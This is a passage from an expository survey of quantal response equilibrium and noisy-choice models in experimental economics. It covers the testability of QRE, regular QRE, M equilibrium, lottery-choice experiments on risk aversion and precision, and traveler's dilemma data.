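Both forms of rescaling remove the stakes along with the units. A researcher who uses one rescaled λ for a game played for cents and the same game played for dollars assumes that higher stakes do not make people more careful. To allow for that effect, the researcher would have to leave payoffs in dollars and apply the same λ to both games, which assumes that people are more careful when the stakes are higher.

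## Whether choice data can refute the model

A good fit is evidence for a model only if the data could have contradicted it. By 2004, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) had matched so many laboratory results that Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended it as the standard benchmark in place of the Nash equilibrium. But *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that the general version of QRE can match any behaviour in any single game. Which behaviour the model rules out therefore depends on the researcher's assumptions about the errors.

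### Errors made to order

The theorem concerns the random-utility form of QRE, in which each player takes the action with the highest sum of expected payoff and random error. The errors average zero, and the logit version assumes that they are i.i.d. Gumbel draws. Haile and colleagues relax the i.i.d. assumption in two ways. The errors can be independent with a different distribution for each action, or correlated with the same distribution for every action. In either case, the theorem shows that in any finite game, any pattern of play that gives each action a positive probability is a QRE for some choice of errors.

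Suppose one action has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 2, and we want a player who takes the worse action 90% of the time. With independent errors, we can give the worse action an error of 1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1. The better action gets an error of 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. Nine times in ten, the worse action's payoff plus error is 2.5, and the player takes it because the better action's total is at most 2.25. The rest of the time, the worse action's total is −12.5 and the player takes the better one.

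Even if the errors are identically distributed, correlation between them can make the worse action the more likely choice. Let the better action's error be a random number between −10 and 10, with all values equally likely. The worse action's error is the same number plus 2, unless the sum exceeds 10, in which case we subtract 20. Each error on its own is then equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. But whenever the better action's error is below 8, which happens 90% of the time, the worse action's error is 2 higher. This is more than the payoff gap of 1, so the worse action is chosen.

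The same method works in games. Once we fix how often every player takes each action, we know each action's expected payoff, so we can construct the errors for one player at a time. In the last four rounds of the Ochs experiment, both players chose the action with the lower expected payoff more often, which no logit QRE allows. Row chose Down 54.5% of the time, although Down was worth 0.118 cents less than Up. If Up has no error and Down has an error of 0.15 cents with probability 0.545 and about −0.18 cents otherwise, Row plays Down exactly as often as in the data. For Column, an error on Right of 0.15 cents with probability 0.715 and about −0.38 cents otherwise also matches the data. These errors take only two values, and QRE requires continuous distributions, but Haile and colleagues show that smooth mixtures of normal distributions can also match the frequencies exactly.

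For three or more actions, the construction uses errors of very different sizes. To get probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, we make the first action's error so large that the player takes that action exactly when the error is positive, which happens 20% of the time. Otherwise, the player takes the second action if its error is positive, which has probability 0.375. The player therefore takes the second action 0.8 × 0.375 = 30% of the time and the third action the remaining 50%.

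Repeating a game thousands of times does not help test the model, because the construction can match any choice frequencies. Under these assumptions, we also can't learn anything about unknown payoffs from the frequencies in a single game. Haile and colleagues present this as a problem for testing QRE, not as an argument against it.

The assumption of logit errors rules out many choice patterns in most games, but not in all. McKelvey and Palfrey studied a game where each player has three actions, one of which risks a loss of 15. Once λ passes a certain level, logit QRE gives that action a probability near zero. Depending on λ, the remaining probability can be split almost any way between the other two actions, as long as the Nash action is at least as likely as the other. The researcher is then fitting one free parameter to essentially one frequency, so a close fit is not surprising. Haile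 and colleagues recommend working out the range of possible predictions for a game before judging how well the model fits it.

### What regular QRE rules out

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of the theorem. Instead of specifying the errors, they place four conditions on the quantal response function:

- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
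- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising an action's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, raises its probability.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

A regular QRE is an equilibrium in which every player's quantal response function meets these four conditions. I.i.d. errors satisfy all four if they can take any value. Correlated errors also do if their joint distribution stays the same when we swap the actions' labels, as with normal errors that have equal variances and equal correlations.

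Monotonicity alone rules out most combinations of choice probabilities in the Ochs game. When Column plays Left more than 20% of the time, Up is Row's better action, so Row must play it more than half the time. When Row plays Up more than half the time, Right is Column's better action, so Column must play Left less than half the time. Both conditions hold only if the probability of Up is between 0.5 and 1 and the probability of Left is between 0.2 and 0.5. This region contains 15% of all combinations. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) gives the same figure for this game.

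The first three blocks of the Ochs data are inside the region. The last four rounds are outside it because Row played Up only 45.5% of the time, below the 50% boundary. The shortfall is at most about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

If each player can have a separate λ, logit QRE can reach every point in the region. In the first block, Row played Up 52.7% of the time and Column played Left 36.6%. A λ of 0.47 for Row and 9.1 for Column reproduces both figures exactly. With one λ for both players, logit QRE can reach only the points on the curve from random play to the Nash equilibrium.

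*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) takes a position between these two. It assumes that both players follow the same rule, that the rule depends only on payoff differences, and that it does not favour any action because of its label, but it leaves the rule's shape open. With two actions each, the player who has more to lose from a mistake must then choose the better action more often. In the first block of the Ochs data, Row had 0.231 cents at stake and chose the better action 52.7% of the time, while Column had 0.060 cents at stake and chose it 63.4% of the time. So no rule of this kind, logit or otherwise, fits both players if they care only about money.

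| Assumption | Share of all combinations of play allowed in the Ochs game |
|---|---|
| Errors average zero and are independent or identically distributed, but not necessarily both | 100% |
| Regular QRE | 15% |
| Regular QRE with the same symmetric rule for both players | about 4% |
| Logit QRE with one λ | a curve with no area |

Regular QRE also restricts how play changes between games. Goeree and colleagues prove that in games like this one, raising Row's prize for (Up, Left) must make Row play Up more often and Column play Left less often. The own-payoff effect therefore does not depend on the logit formula. They also compare two versions of a matching-pennies game, with prizes of 9 and 0. The regions that regular QRE allows in the two versions meet only at completely random play, so data from both give a much stronger test than data from either alone.

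Goeree and colleagues accept the theorem that QRE can fit the frequencies in any data set perfectly if the researcher can choose the errors freely. They also show that fairly ordinary errors can violate monotonicity. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal errors whose variances are 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The player then takes the worst action about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. (They give the first figure as about one half, which is its limit as the first variance grows.) They know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way, but the example shows that monotonicity is an extra assumption about behaviour and does not follow from random utility.

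Friedman and Mauersberger point out that responsiveness does not restrict play within a single game, because it concerns what happens when payoffs change. Researchers can therefore use data from one game to test whether players choose better actions more often, given correct beliefs, but can learn little from it about how those choices would respond to different payoffs.

The axioms are also safer than i.i.d. errors when researchers pool data from different people. In *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011), Golman shows that the population generally does not behave like one person with i.i.d. errors, even if each individual has them. But if every individual's quantal response function is regular, so is the population's.

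### Keeping only the order of payoffs

Regular QRE still requires correct beliefs, a requirement that Goeree and Louis (2021) weaken in *M Equilibrium*. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs under their beliefs more often, and those beliefs must rank the actions in the same order as the other players' actual behaviour would. An M equilibrium, which has no λ to estimate, consists of the largest set of choices and the largest set of beliefs that together meet these conditions.

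In the Ochs game, the allowed choices form the same region as before, but the allowed beliefs cover a much larger area. Row can believe that Column plays Left 90% of the time when the true figure is 35%, because Up is better at either frequency. Column can expect any frequency of Up above one half. The idea is that players have no reason to revise beliefs that already rank their actions correctly.

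Friedman and Mauersberger note that in every game, M equilibrium and regular QRE allow the same full set of choices. A researcher can therefore check whether data are consistent with any regular QRE without solving for an equilibrium. The researcher computes each action's expected payoff from the observed frequencies and checks that actions with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often.

The allowed sets shrink quickly as games grow. Goeree and Louis calculate that in a game with three players and three actions each, any one M equilibrium contains less than 0.5% of all possible patterns of play, and all of them together contain less than a sixth. In smaller games the predictions can be too vague, and *S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises the allowed choice sets as unrealistically large even in simple games. It also criticises the belief condition as too strict in other games, because players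 must rank even the bad actions correctly, though a player who knows which action is best may not care which of the others is worst.

### Rescaling payoffs and adding a constant

In standard game theory, rescaling a player's payoffs or adding a constant to them doesn't change the predictions. As shown earlier, rescaling changes the logit rule's predictions, and adding a constant changes those of Luce's ratio rule. Friedman shows that every regular quantal response function is affected by at least one of these changes.

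An example with two actions shows why. Suppose a rule's choice probabilities stay the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. If the payoffs are 2 and 1, doubling them gives 4 and 2, and then subtracting 1 from each gives 3 and 1. Under this rule, the probabilities should not have changed. But the first action's payoff has risen from 2 to 3 while the second's is still 1, so responsiveness requires the first action's probability to rise.

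A choice rule can be nearly unaffected by both adding a constant to the payoffs and rescaling them only if it is close to random. If adding a constant has no effect, the choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two payoffs. Rescaling can make that gap as small as we like, and the probabilities approach one half as it shrinks. A rule that barely reacts to rescaling must therefore stay near one half at every gap.

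Goeree and colleagues argue that adding a constant to every payoff may change people's choices. Someone choosing between amounts of a few pennies is unlikely to misjudge them by 25 cents, but would often do so with hundreds of dollars. If errors grow with the size of the payoffs, a rule based on ratios may be more realistic than one based on differences.

Friedman moves the noise from actions to beliefs. In a noisy belief equilibrium, players always choose a best response to their beliefs, which vary randomly around the other players' true behaviour. Rescaling payoffs or adding a constant does not change which action is best, so neither affects the predictions. This fits the payoff-magnitude experiment mentioned earlier, although Friedman acknowledges that higher stakes have changed behaviour in some other games.

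In any single matching-pennies game, noisy beliefs allow exactly the same choice frequencies as regular QRE. In the Ochs game, Row chooses Up when Row believes that the probability of Left is above 0.2. If half of Row's beliefs are above the true probability and half are below, Row plays Up more than half the time whenever the true probability is above 0.2. Monotonicity in regular QRE requires the same. Frequencies from one such game therefore cannot distinguish players who respond noisily to correct beliefs from players who respond perfectly to noisy ones. Adding an action that is always worse than another would help, because players choose the worse action with positive probability under QRE but never choose it if only their beliefs are noisy.

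### Tests that compare games

In the theorem, the distribution of errors can change completely from one game to the next. If we instead assume that it stays the same, behaviour in one game limits what behaviour the model allows in another. Haile and colleagues propose tests based on this idea.

One way to test the model is to change the payoffs. Suppose a player's three actions have expected payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 in one game and 3, 3 and 2 in another. Because the third action gains the most and the first gains the least, the model predicts that neither the third action's probability nor the combined probability of the second and third will fall. This holds for any distribution of errors that is the same in both games, even if the errors are correlated.

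Another test removes actions. If someone chooses a over b 90% of the time and a over c 80% of the time, they must choose a at least 70% of the time when all three are available. With errors added to payoffs, b beats a in 10% of cases and c beats a in 20%, so at least one of them beats a in no more than 30% of cases. Removing an action in a game usually changes the other players' behaviour, and with it the payoffs. Haile and colleagues avoid this by using games in which the second player sees the first player's move, and by removing only the first player's actions. The second player's response to each remaining action should then stay the same.

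*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) uses a condition called cyclic monotonicity, which every random-utility QRE must meet if the errors keep the same distribution across games. A player in game A could copy their behaviour in game B by taking, for each possible set of errors, the action they would take in B. This would give them B's choice frequencies and B's average error. Their actual choices in A must be at least as good, and the same argument applies to B. When we add the two comparisons, the average errors cancel, so swapping the choice frequencies between the two games cannot raise the total expected payoff. This condition involves only observable quantities.

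For example, suppose the better action pays 3 in game A and 1 in game B, the other action pays 0 in both, and the player takes the better action 80% of the time in A and 90% in B. The total expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.3. Swapping the frequencies raises it to 0.9 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.5, so no fixed distribution of errors can produce this behaviour, although a distribution chosen for just one of the games can match that game. With more games, the total must not rise when the frequencies are moved from each game to the next around any cycle.

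Melo and colleagues applied the test to a series of laboratory matching-pennies games. They rejected QRE for the pooled data, but could not reject quantal response behaviour for more than half of the individual participants. Differences in precision between people cannot by themselves explain the pooled result, because if everyone meets the condition with the same expected payoffs, their average choice frequencies meet it too. The rejection therefore suggests that some participants did not meet it, perhaps because they cared about something besides expected money or had wrong beliefs about the others.

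The test assumes that money equals utility. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) drops that assumption and estimates both the utility of money and the distribution of errors from the data. The 100 participants, recruited at the University of Vienna, each played 200 matching-pennies games with changing opponents. Each player could win a prize that varied from game to game between 10 and 48, while the player's other payoffs stayed at 8 or 16.

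The method relies on changes in the opponent's prize, which alter how the opponent plays but leave the player's own payoffs the same. The player's expected advantage from one action over the other then changes linearly with the opponent's choice probability, whatever the utility of money is, so any curve in the relationship between the opponent's probability and the player's must come from the errors. The researchers can estimate the error distribution separately for each value of the player's own prize, and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) requires these estimates to agree.

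The logit form fit the data badly. The estimated distribution of the difference between the two actions' errors had more small values, more very large values and fewer moderate ones than a logistic distribution with the same variance. Participants also favoured the action at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more than it did. This bias violates monotonicity, because participants can choose the top action more often even when it is slightly worse.

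The test rejected QRE for the population under every set of assumptions. But with so many choices, even a small discrepancy leads to rejection, and QRE with a flexible error distribution still achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over random choice. The results for individuals depended heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Participants for whom the test rejected quantal response |
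|---|---|
| Utility equals money, logit errors | 70% |
| Only one of these two assumptions | about 50% |
| Neither assumption | 30% |

Hoelzemann and colleagues could not reject quantal response for 70% of participants under the flexible version. This is weak support if the test would miss most violations, so they also ran the test on simulated players with 200 choices each. It rejected quantal response for at least about 94% of the simulated players who responded noisily to wrong beliefs about their opponents. The test might still miss other kinds of violation, and the flexible version also allows the top-of-screen bias that regular QRE rules out.

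The simulations also show that wrong assumptions can lead a test to reject a correct theory. With 2,000 choices from players who followed QRE, a test at the 5% level rejected QRE in more than 90% of samples when the researchers wrongly assumed that utility equalled money. The flexible test rejected it in 7% or 8%.

### Three claims behind logit QRE

Logit QRE combines three claims: people make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff, the logit formula describes how much less often, and players have correct beliefs about each other. If the first claim is false, so is the second, but beliefs could still be correct, as they can be for players who make mistakes at a fixed rate. The second or third claim can also be false on its own. For example, players with normally distributed errors respond to payoffs and can have correct beliefs, but the logit formula does not describe their choices.

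Wrong beliefs are harder to detect from choices alone. Suppose both players in the Ochs game follow the logit rule with a λ of 1.5, with payoffs measured in cents, but each expects the other to choose at random. This is a noisy version of the first step in a level-k model, in which players reason a limited number of steps about each other. Row plays Up 65% of the time. Column thinks Left and Right are equally good and chooses each half the time, although Right is worth 0.34 cents more. A researcher who assumed correct beliefs would estimate Column's λ as zero and conclude that Column ignored payoffs.

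The individual test by Hoelzemann and colleagues compares each participant's choices with the opponents' actual behaviour, so the 30% for whom it rejected the model might include people who responded sensibly to wrong beliefs. To check for this, researchers can ask participants what they expect the others to do. Goeree and Louis review many such experiments. In games with three actions per player, typically 45% to 75% of choices are best responses to the participant's own stated beliefs, and departures that sacrifice more expected payoff are less common than those that sacrifice less. The stated beliefs predict opponents' choices better than chance but are generally not correct, even when participants could learn from repeated play.

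Goeree and Louis (2018), an earlier version of the M equilibrium paper, also tested more directly whether beliefs were correct. Participants played five variations of a matching-pennies game for which Nash equilibrium, several versions of QRE and the level-k model each predicted no change in behaviour. Both choices and stated beliefs differed substantially between the variations, and beliefs did not match choices in any of them. The results were consistent with M equilibrium, which requires choices to follow the order of expected payoffs but not beliefs to be correct.

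## Experiments on individual decisions

In lottery experiments, the experimenter states every probability and payoff, and nobody has to guess what anyone else will do. If people still give different answers to the same question, wrong beliefs about other players cannot be the reason.

These experiments depend on an assumption about what people value. Someone who prefers a sure $5 to a gamble with a higher average payoff may be making a mistake or may dislike risk. Researchers have to estimate the noise and the attitude to risk from the same choices, so an error in one estimate can distort the other.

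### How often people reverse their choices

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave people 100 choices between two lotteries and repeated all of them on a separate occasion. Citing this study and several others in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) note that people often reverse 15% to 30% of their choices when they see the same pairs again.

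A reversal rate is higher than the underlying error rate. If someone picks one lottery with probability p each time, the chance that two choices differ is 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of 15% corresponds to picking the favoured lottery 92% of the time, and 30% to 82% of the time. Under the logit rule, the reversal rate is 50% when the payoffs are equal, 39% when λ times the payoff gap is 1, 21% when it is 2 and 3.5% when it is 4.

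This calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the ones before it. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested part of that assumption with 204 people. Each person saw the same 12 pairs twice, once right after a question where most people would take the riskier lottery and once right after a question where most would take the safer one. The average effect of the preceding choice on the next was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.008, so there was no sign that people tended to repeat or alternate their answers. The test covers only the immediately preceding choice, and it assumes that people no longer remember an answer they gave fifty questions earlier.

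People reverse their choices less often as the payoff gap grows. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) showed 155 people 47 pairs of gambles four times each. Any two answers to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time, and they agreed more often when the gambles' expected values were further apart, which a tremble would not produce. Whether the questions came in the same or a different order made no difference, so their order did not cause the variation. In an earlier experiment by Hey with a larger version of the same set of gambles, answers agreed 89.8% of the time, although Hey compared only neighbouring rounds.

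People in Spicer and colleagues' experiment became more consistent with repetition, but no more likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value or expected utility. Their choices moved closer to simple rules of thumb. Suppose someone always takes the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, and that gamble has the higher expected value in half the pairs and the lower in the other half, by similar amounts. This person never reverses a choice, yet their estimated λ in a logit model based on expected value would be zero. The precision λ measures how closely choices follow the payoffs the researcher specified, rather than how consistent the choices are.

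Some reversals may also be deliberate. The experimenters paid each participant for one randomly selected choice, so someone who took each gamble half the time effectively held a mixture of the two. An expected-utility maximiser gains nothing from this mixture, but a person who likes to hedge might prefer it.

### Small gaps that are easy to see

The logit rule implies that a small payoff gap leads to frequent mistakes, whatever creates the gap. Loomes and Sugden tested this in 1998 by asking 92 people to make each of 45 choices twice. In 40 of the pairs, each lottery had some advantage over the other, and people reversed 676 of 3,680 choices, or 18.4%. In the other five pairs, one lottery was better in every respect. Usually its chance of the best prize was five percentage points higher and its chance of the worst prize was five points lower. People took the worse lottery in only 13 of 920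 choices, or 1.4%.

Loomes and colleagues point out that the expected values were mostly closer together in these five pairs, so the logit rule predicts at least as many mistakes there as in the others. They illustrate the problem with two lotteries that each pay €20 half the time. Otherwise, one pays nothing and the other pays 5 cents. The expected values differ by 2.5 cents. Suppose someone picks the better of two lotteries 90% of the time when their expected values differ by €1, which implies a λ of about 2.2 per euro. The logit rule then predicts that this person takes the worse of the €20 lotteries 49% of the time.

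The error rate is likely low because these comparisons require no trade-off. A person choosing between a large, unlikely prize and a small, likely one has to weigh money against probability, whereas a lottery that is better in every respect is easy to recognise. So the amount of noise depends on how hard the comparison is as well as on how much is at stake. People still make some errors in easy comparisons. Spicer and colleagues excluded 11 of their 166 participants for choosing the clearly better gamble in fewer than 10 of 12 attempts.

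When one lottery in a pair is obviously worse, a researcher can assume that people discard it before they deliberate, or can model the choice with a small tremble in place of logit noise. Either approach can fit the data, but the researcher then has to decide which comparisons count as obvious.

### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

A common way to model attitudes to risk is to turn each amount of money m into a utility,

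u(m) = m^(1−r) / (1−r)

where r is the person's risk aversion. (At r = 1, the utility is log m.) The expected utility of a lottery is its expected payoff measured in these utilities. At r = 0, the person cares only about average money, and as r rises, a lottery becomes worth less compared with a sure amount.

Researchers often use this expected utility as the payoff in the logit rule. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that under this combination a higher r, which should mean more risk aversion, can raise the predicted probability of choosing the riskier option. An earlier version of the paper, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), gives an example with a sure $5 and a lottery that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. People with r below about 0.19 prefer the lottery, and everyone else prefers the sure amount. The next table applies the logit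 rule with λ = 1 to three people who all prefer the $5.

| Risk aversion r | Sure amount worth as much as the lottery | Utility of $5 | Expected utility of the lottery | P(lottery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 5.981 | 4.713 | 0.220 |
| 2 | $1.11 | −0.200 | −0.902 | 0.331 |
| 5 | $1.03 | −0.0004 | −0.225 | 0.444 |

The most risk-averse person values the lottery at barely more than its worst outcome, yet the model predicts that this person will take it 44% of the time. This happens because a higher r also flattens the utility function. The utility difference between $1 and $5 is 1.98 at r = 0.75 but only 0.25 at r = 5. As r grows, all utility differences between amounts of at least $1 shrink toward zero, so the choice probabilities under the logit rule approach 50%.

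A higher λ does not remove the problem. At λ = 10, the probability of taking the lottery is almost zero at r = 0.75 but about 10% at r = 5. A different error distribution does not remove it either, because with i.i.d. errors the choice probabilities for two options depend only on their utility difference. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same reversal eventually occurs for every pair in which less risk-averse people prefer one lottery and more risk-averse people prefer the other, provided neither lottery is better in every respect. The result covers the utility function above and the other standard one, in which risk aversion depends on absolute amounts of money.

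The reversal starts at a lower r when stakes are higher. In the example, the probability of taking the lottery starts to rise at r = 0.75. Multiplying all the payoffs by larger and larger numbers lowers this turning point toward 0.19, the value at which a person is indifferent.

The reversal also means that two people with very different values of r can make the same choices. At λ = 1, someone who takes the lottery a third of the time could have an r of 0.32 or 2. No value of r brings the probability of taking the lottery below 22%, so the model with this λ cannot describe a cautious person who takes it one time in ten.

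The same problem arises with delayed payments, because heavy discounting makes all future amounts nearly worthless and so nearly equal in value. It matters less in practice: in the experiment that Apesteguia and Ballester examined, the reversal would start only at a yearly discount rate of 425%.

### Noise in the preference and contextual utility

One remedy is to put the noise on the preference parameter. In a random-parameter model, a person's risk aversion varies around r from one moment to the next, and the person always takes the better option given its current value. In the example, this means taking the lottery whenever current risk aversion is below 0.19. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, the probability of taking the lottery is

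P(lottery) = 1 / [1 + exp(λ(r − 0.19))]

which always falls as r rises. The precision λ now has units of one over risk aversion, so its value is not comparable with a λ from the ordinary logit rule.

A person in this model never chooses a lottery that is worse in every respect, because no level of risk aversion would favour it. The predicted error rate of zero is close to the 1.4% observed in Loomes and Sugden's experiment, and adding a tremble, a small chance of choosing at random, can account for the remaining mistakes.

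In *Stochastically more risk averse*, Wilcox (2008) proposes a different remedy called contextual utility. It keeps the noise on utility but divides the utility difference between the two options by the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes in the pair ($60 and $1 in the example). Flattening the utility function shrinks both differences, so the ratio does not fall to zero. Wilcox took the idea from perception experiments in which people confused a given pair of tones more often when they heard a wider range of tones.

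The next table gives the probability of taking the lottery for the same three people.

| Risk aversion r | Logit on utility, λ = 1 | Noise on r, λ = 2.5 | Contextual utility, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.220 | 0.20 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.444 | under 0.001 | 0.011 |

Both remedies restore the expected order. Wilcox proves this for contextual utility when the two lotteries have the same average payoff and involve three possible outcomes in total. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this result can fail with more than three outcomes. Their own proof, for random-parameter models, covers any pair of lotteries that risk aversion puts in order. With a co-author, they later extend this approach to people who differ in both risk and time preferences (2024).

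With the utility function above, both remedies also imply that multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves choices unchanged, which is not true under the ordinary logit rule.

When predicting new choices, changing the noise model may make far more difference than changing the utility theory. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models, each combined with expected utility and with a theory in which people distort probabilities. In Orme and Hey's data, the noise model called contextual utility explained choices at least as well as the others tested, and its advantage was larger in prediction.

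### A λ that depends on risk aversion

Apesteguia and Ballester fitted the logit model and the random-parameter model to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. They also fitted the models separately to the people who chose the safer lottery most often.

| People included | r, logit on utility | λ, logit on utility | r, noise on r | λ, noise on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.275 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
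| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 4.60 | 1.23 | 2.79 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.47 | 129 | 1.87 | 2.68 |

The random-parameter estimate of risk aversion is higher than the logit estimate, as the theory predicts, by 14% for the whole sample and 28% for the most risk-averse fifth. The models differ much more in λ. In the logit model, λ for the most risk-averse half is about 17 times that for the whole sample, and it is higher still for the most risk-averse fifth, though with a standard error of 118. In the random-parameter model, where the noise is on r, λ barely changes across these groups.

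Cautious Danes have a flatter estimated utility function, so it takes a higher λ to turn small utility differences into fairly predictable choices. The estimated r changes the unit of utility, and λ has to be rescaled to match, as it does when payoffs are converted from dollars to cents. The higher λ is therefore not evidence that cautious Danes are many times more rational.

Wilcox found the same pattern in individuals. In Hey's experiment, 53 people each made 500 choices, enough to estimate r and λ separately for each person. The logarithm of λ rose almost linearly with r, with a slope of 4.24, so a person whose r was higher by 1 typically had a λ about 70 times as high. Most of the apparent variation in λ between these people could therefore reflect differences in risk aversion.

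Wilcox shows that building this relationship into the model, while keeping the noise on utility, would work for Hey's lotteries, which paid between £0 and £150, but not for lotteries that paid £100, £150 or £200. Over that range, a high enough r would again make every option look nearly the same.

Differences between people complicate modeling even without this scaling problem. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions that researchers place on choice errors and found support for two. None of the restrictions on how people differ held, although these give models of pooled data much of their power.

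### Telling the two kinds of noise apart

Models with noise on values and models with noise on preferences make different predictions about how people price lotteries. Loomes and colleagues asked people what sure amount of money would be as good as a given lottery and, separately, what probability of winning €120 would be as good. Each person answered every question six times, so the researchers could measure how much the answers varied.

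If the noise is in the value of the lottery, a lottery whose perceived value varies more should have more variable answers on both scales. If the noise is in risk aversion, the order of the lotteries should reverse from one scale to the other. The table shows why for two of the experiment's lotteries. It compares a moment when the person cares only about the average payoff with one when their utility is the square root of the payoff (r = 0.5).

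| Lottery | Sure amount, r = 0 | Sure amount, r = 0.5 | Chance of €120, r = 0 | Chance of €120, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €84 with probability 0.25 | €21.00 | €5.25 | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| €22 with probability 0.8 | €17.60 | €14.08 | 14.7% | 34.3% |

A change in risk aversion has a large effect on the sure amount for the long shot, because the long shot is very risky and the sure amount is safe. The same change hardly affects the comparison between the long shot and a small chance of €120, because those two are more alike. For the safer lottery, the change hardly affects the sure amount but has a large effect on the comparison with a chance of €120.

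The results were strong evidence against noise on values, and Loomes and colleagues concluded that random preferences may be a better starting point. They also found that some people's underlying preferences were circular in a way that no model of errors could explain. This is a problem for both kinds of noise, because a person who gives every lottery a single value cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

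Response times offer another way to study the noise. In the drift-diffusion model, with sensitivity, jitter and caution all equal to 1, a payoff gap of 3 gives a mean decision time of 0.33 and an accuracy of 99.8%. With a gap of 0.2, the mean time rises to 0.99 and accuracy falls to 60%. If people make mistakes mainly when options seem nearly equal, those mistakes should tend to occur in slow decisions.

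Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, studied people who chose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Typically, they chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, then priced the unlikely one higher. These choices took significantly longer than choices that agreed with the prices. Alós–Ferrer and colleagues attribute the pattern to noisy valuations combined with a tendency to overprice long shots. A tremble, such as pressing the wrong key, does not explain the delay, because it would give people no reason to take longer. Noise alone does not explain why the reversals typically go in this direction. A logit model fitted to both tasks would treat the overpricing as part of the person's preferences or as low precision.

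### Whether a person's λ is stable

If λ is a personal trait, people who are precise in one task should also be precise in another. But estimates of individual parameters can be so imprecise that a stable trait appears unstable. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox followed the design of Orme and Hey's experiment to simulate people whose risk attitudes and precision never changed. Wilcox estimated each person's parameters from 100 choices and used the estimates to predict 50 choices over a different set of payoffs.

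The estimates typically explained barely 10% of the differences between people in how often they took the safer lottery, while the true choice probabilities would have explained 60% to 70%. Counting each person's safe choices in the first task predicted the second task better than the fitted model did, even though the model was correct. A weak correlation between two tasks is therefore poor evidence that people's precision has changed, especially when each task has only a few dozen choices.

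Some evidence suggests that behaviour shifts within a single session. In Spicer and colleagues' experiment, a person's answers agreed less often when the two rounds were further apart. If people had kept the same preferences and λ throughout, and had answered independently each time, the distance between rounds would not have affected how often their answers agreed. Several older experiments, including Orme and Hey's, also found that people drifted toward safer choices as they went on, but Wilcox's 2024 experiment did not.

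Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, treat λ as an ability that a teacher or psychologist could measure from how someone plays a game. They applied the logit rule to logs from Aqualab, an educational science game with many possible actions at each point. They estimated one set of action values for all players and put these values on a common scale, so that a larger λ could not be confused with larger payoffs. They then estimated a λ for each player. Players with a higher λ collected more rewards, completed more tasks and played more efficiently.

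This shows that λ reflects something about performance in that game, but the rewards and the estimates of λ come from the same actions. The result does not show that the same players would have a high λ in another game, or in the same game a month later. Xu and Ji acknowledge that in an earlier model of this kind, differences in goals, strategy or understanding of the task could be mistaken for differences in λ. Their own model also uses one set of values for all players, so a skilled player who ignores the rewards in order to explore could get the same low λ as someone who does not know how to play.

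## Experiments on games

One player's errors change what is best for the other, so a little noise can move behaviour in a game far from the Nash equilibrium. Experimenters have tested this with games in which changing the payoffs leaves part of the Nash prediction the same but shifts the corresponding QRE prediction.

### Claims in the traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money within a fixed range. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty R to the player who claimed less. As long as R is more than one cent, it is always better to claim one cent less than the other player. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both players to make the lowest possible claim, whether the penalty is 5 cents or 80.

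In *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) let players claim between 80 and 200 cents and varied the penalty between groups. Each group played ten rounds with changing partners. The table gives the average claim in the last five rounds and, for comparison, the best claim against someone who picks at random.

| Penalty R | Nash claim | Best claim against a random player | Average claim observed |
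|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 190 | 195 |
| 10 | 80 | 180 | 186 |
| 20 | 80 | 160 | 119 |
| 25 | 80 | 150 | 138 |
| 50 | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 81 |

The Nash equilibrium predicts claims almost exactly at the highest penalty but is off by more than a dollar at the lowest. When the penalty was small, claims did not fall as players gained experience.

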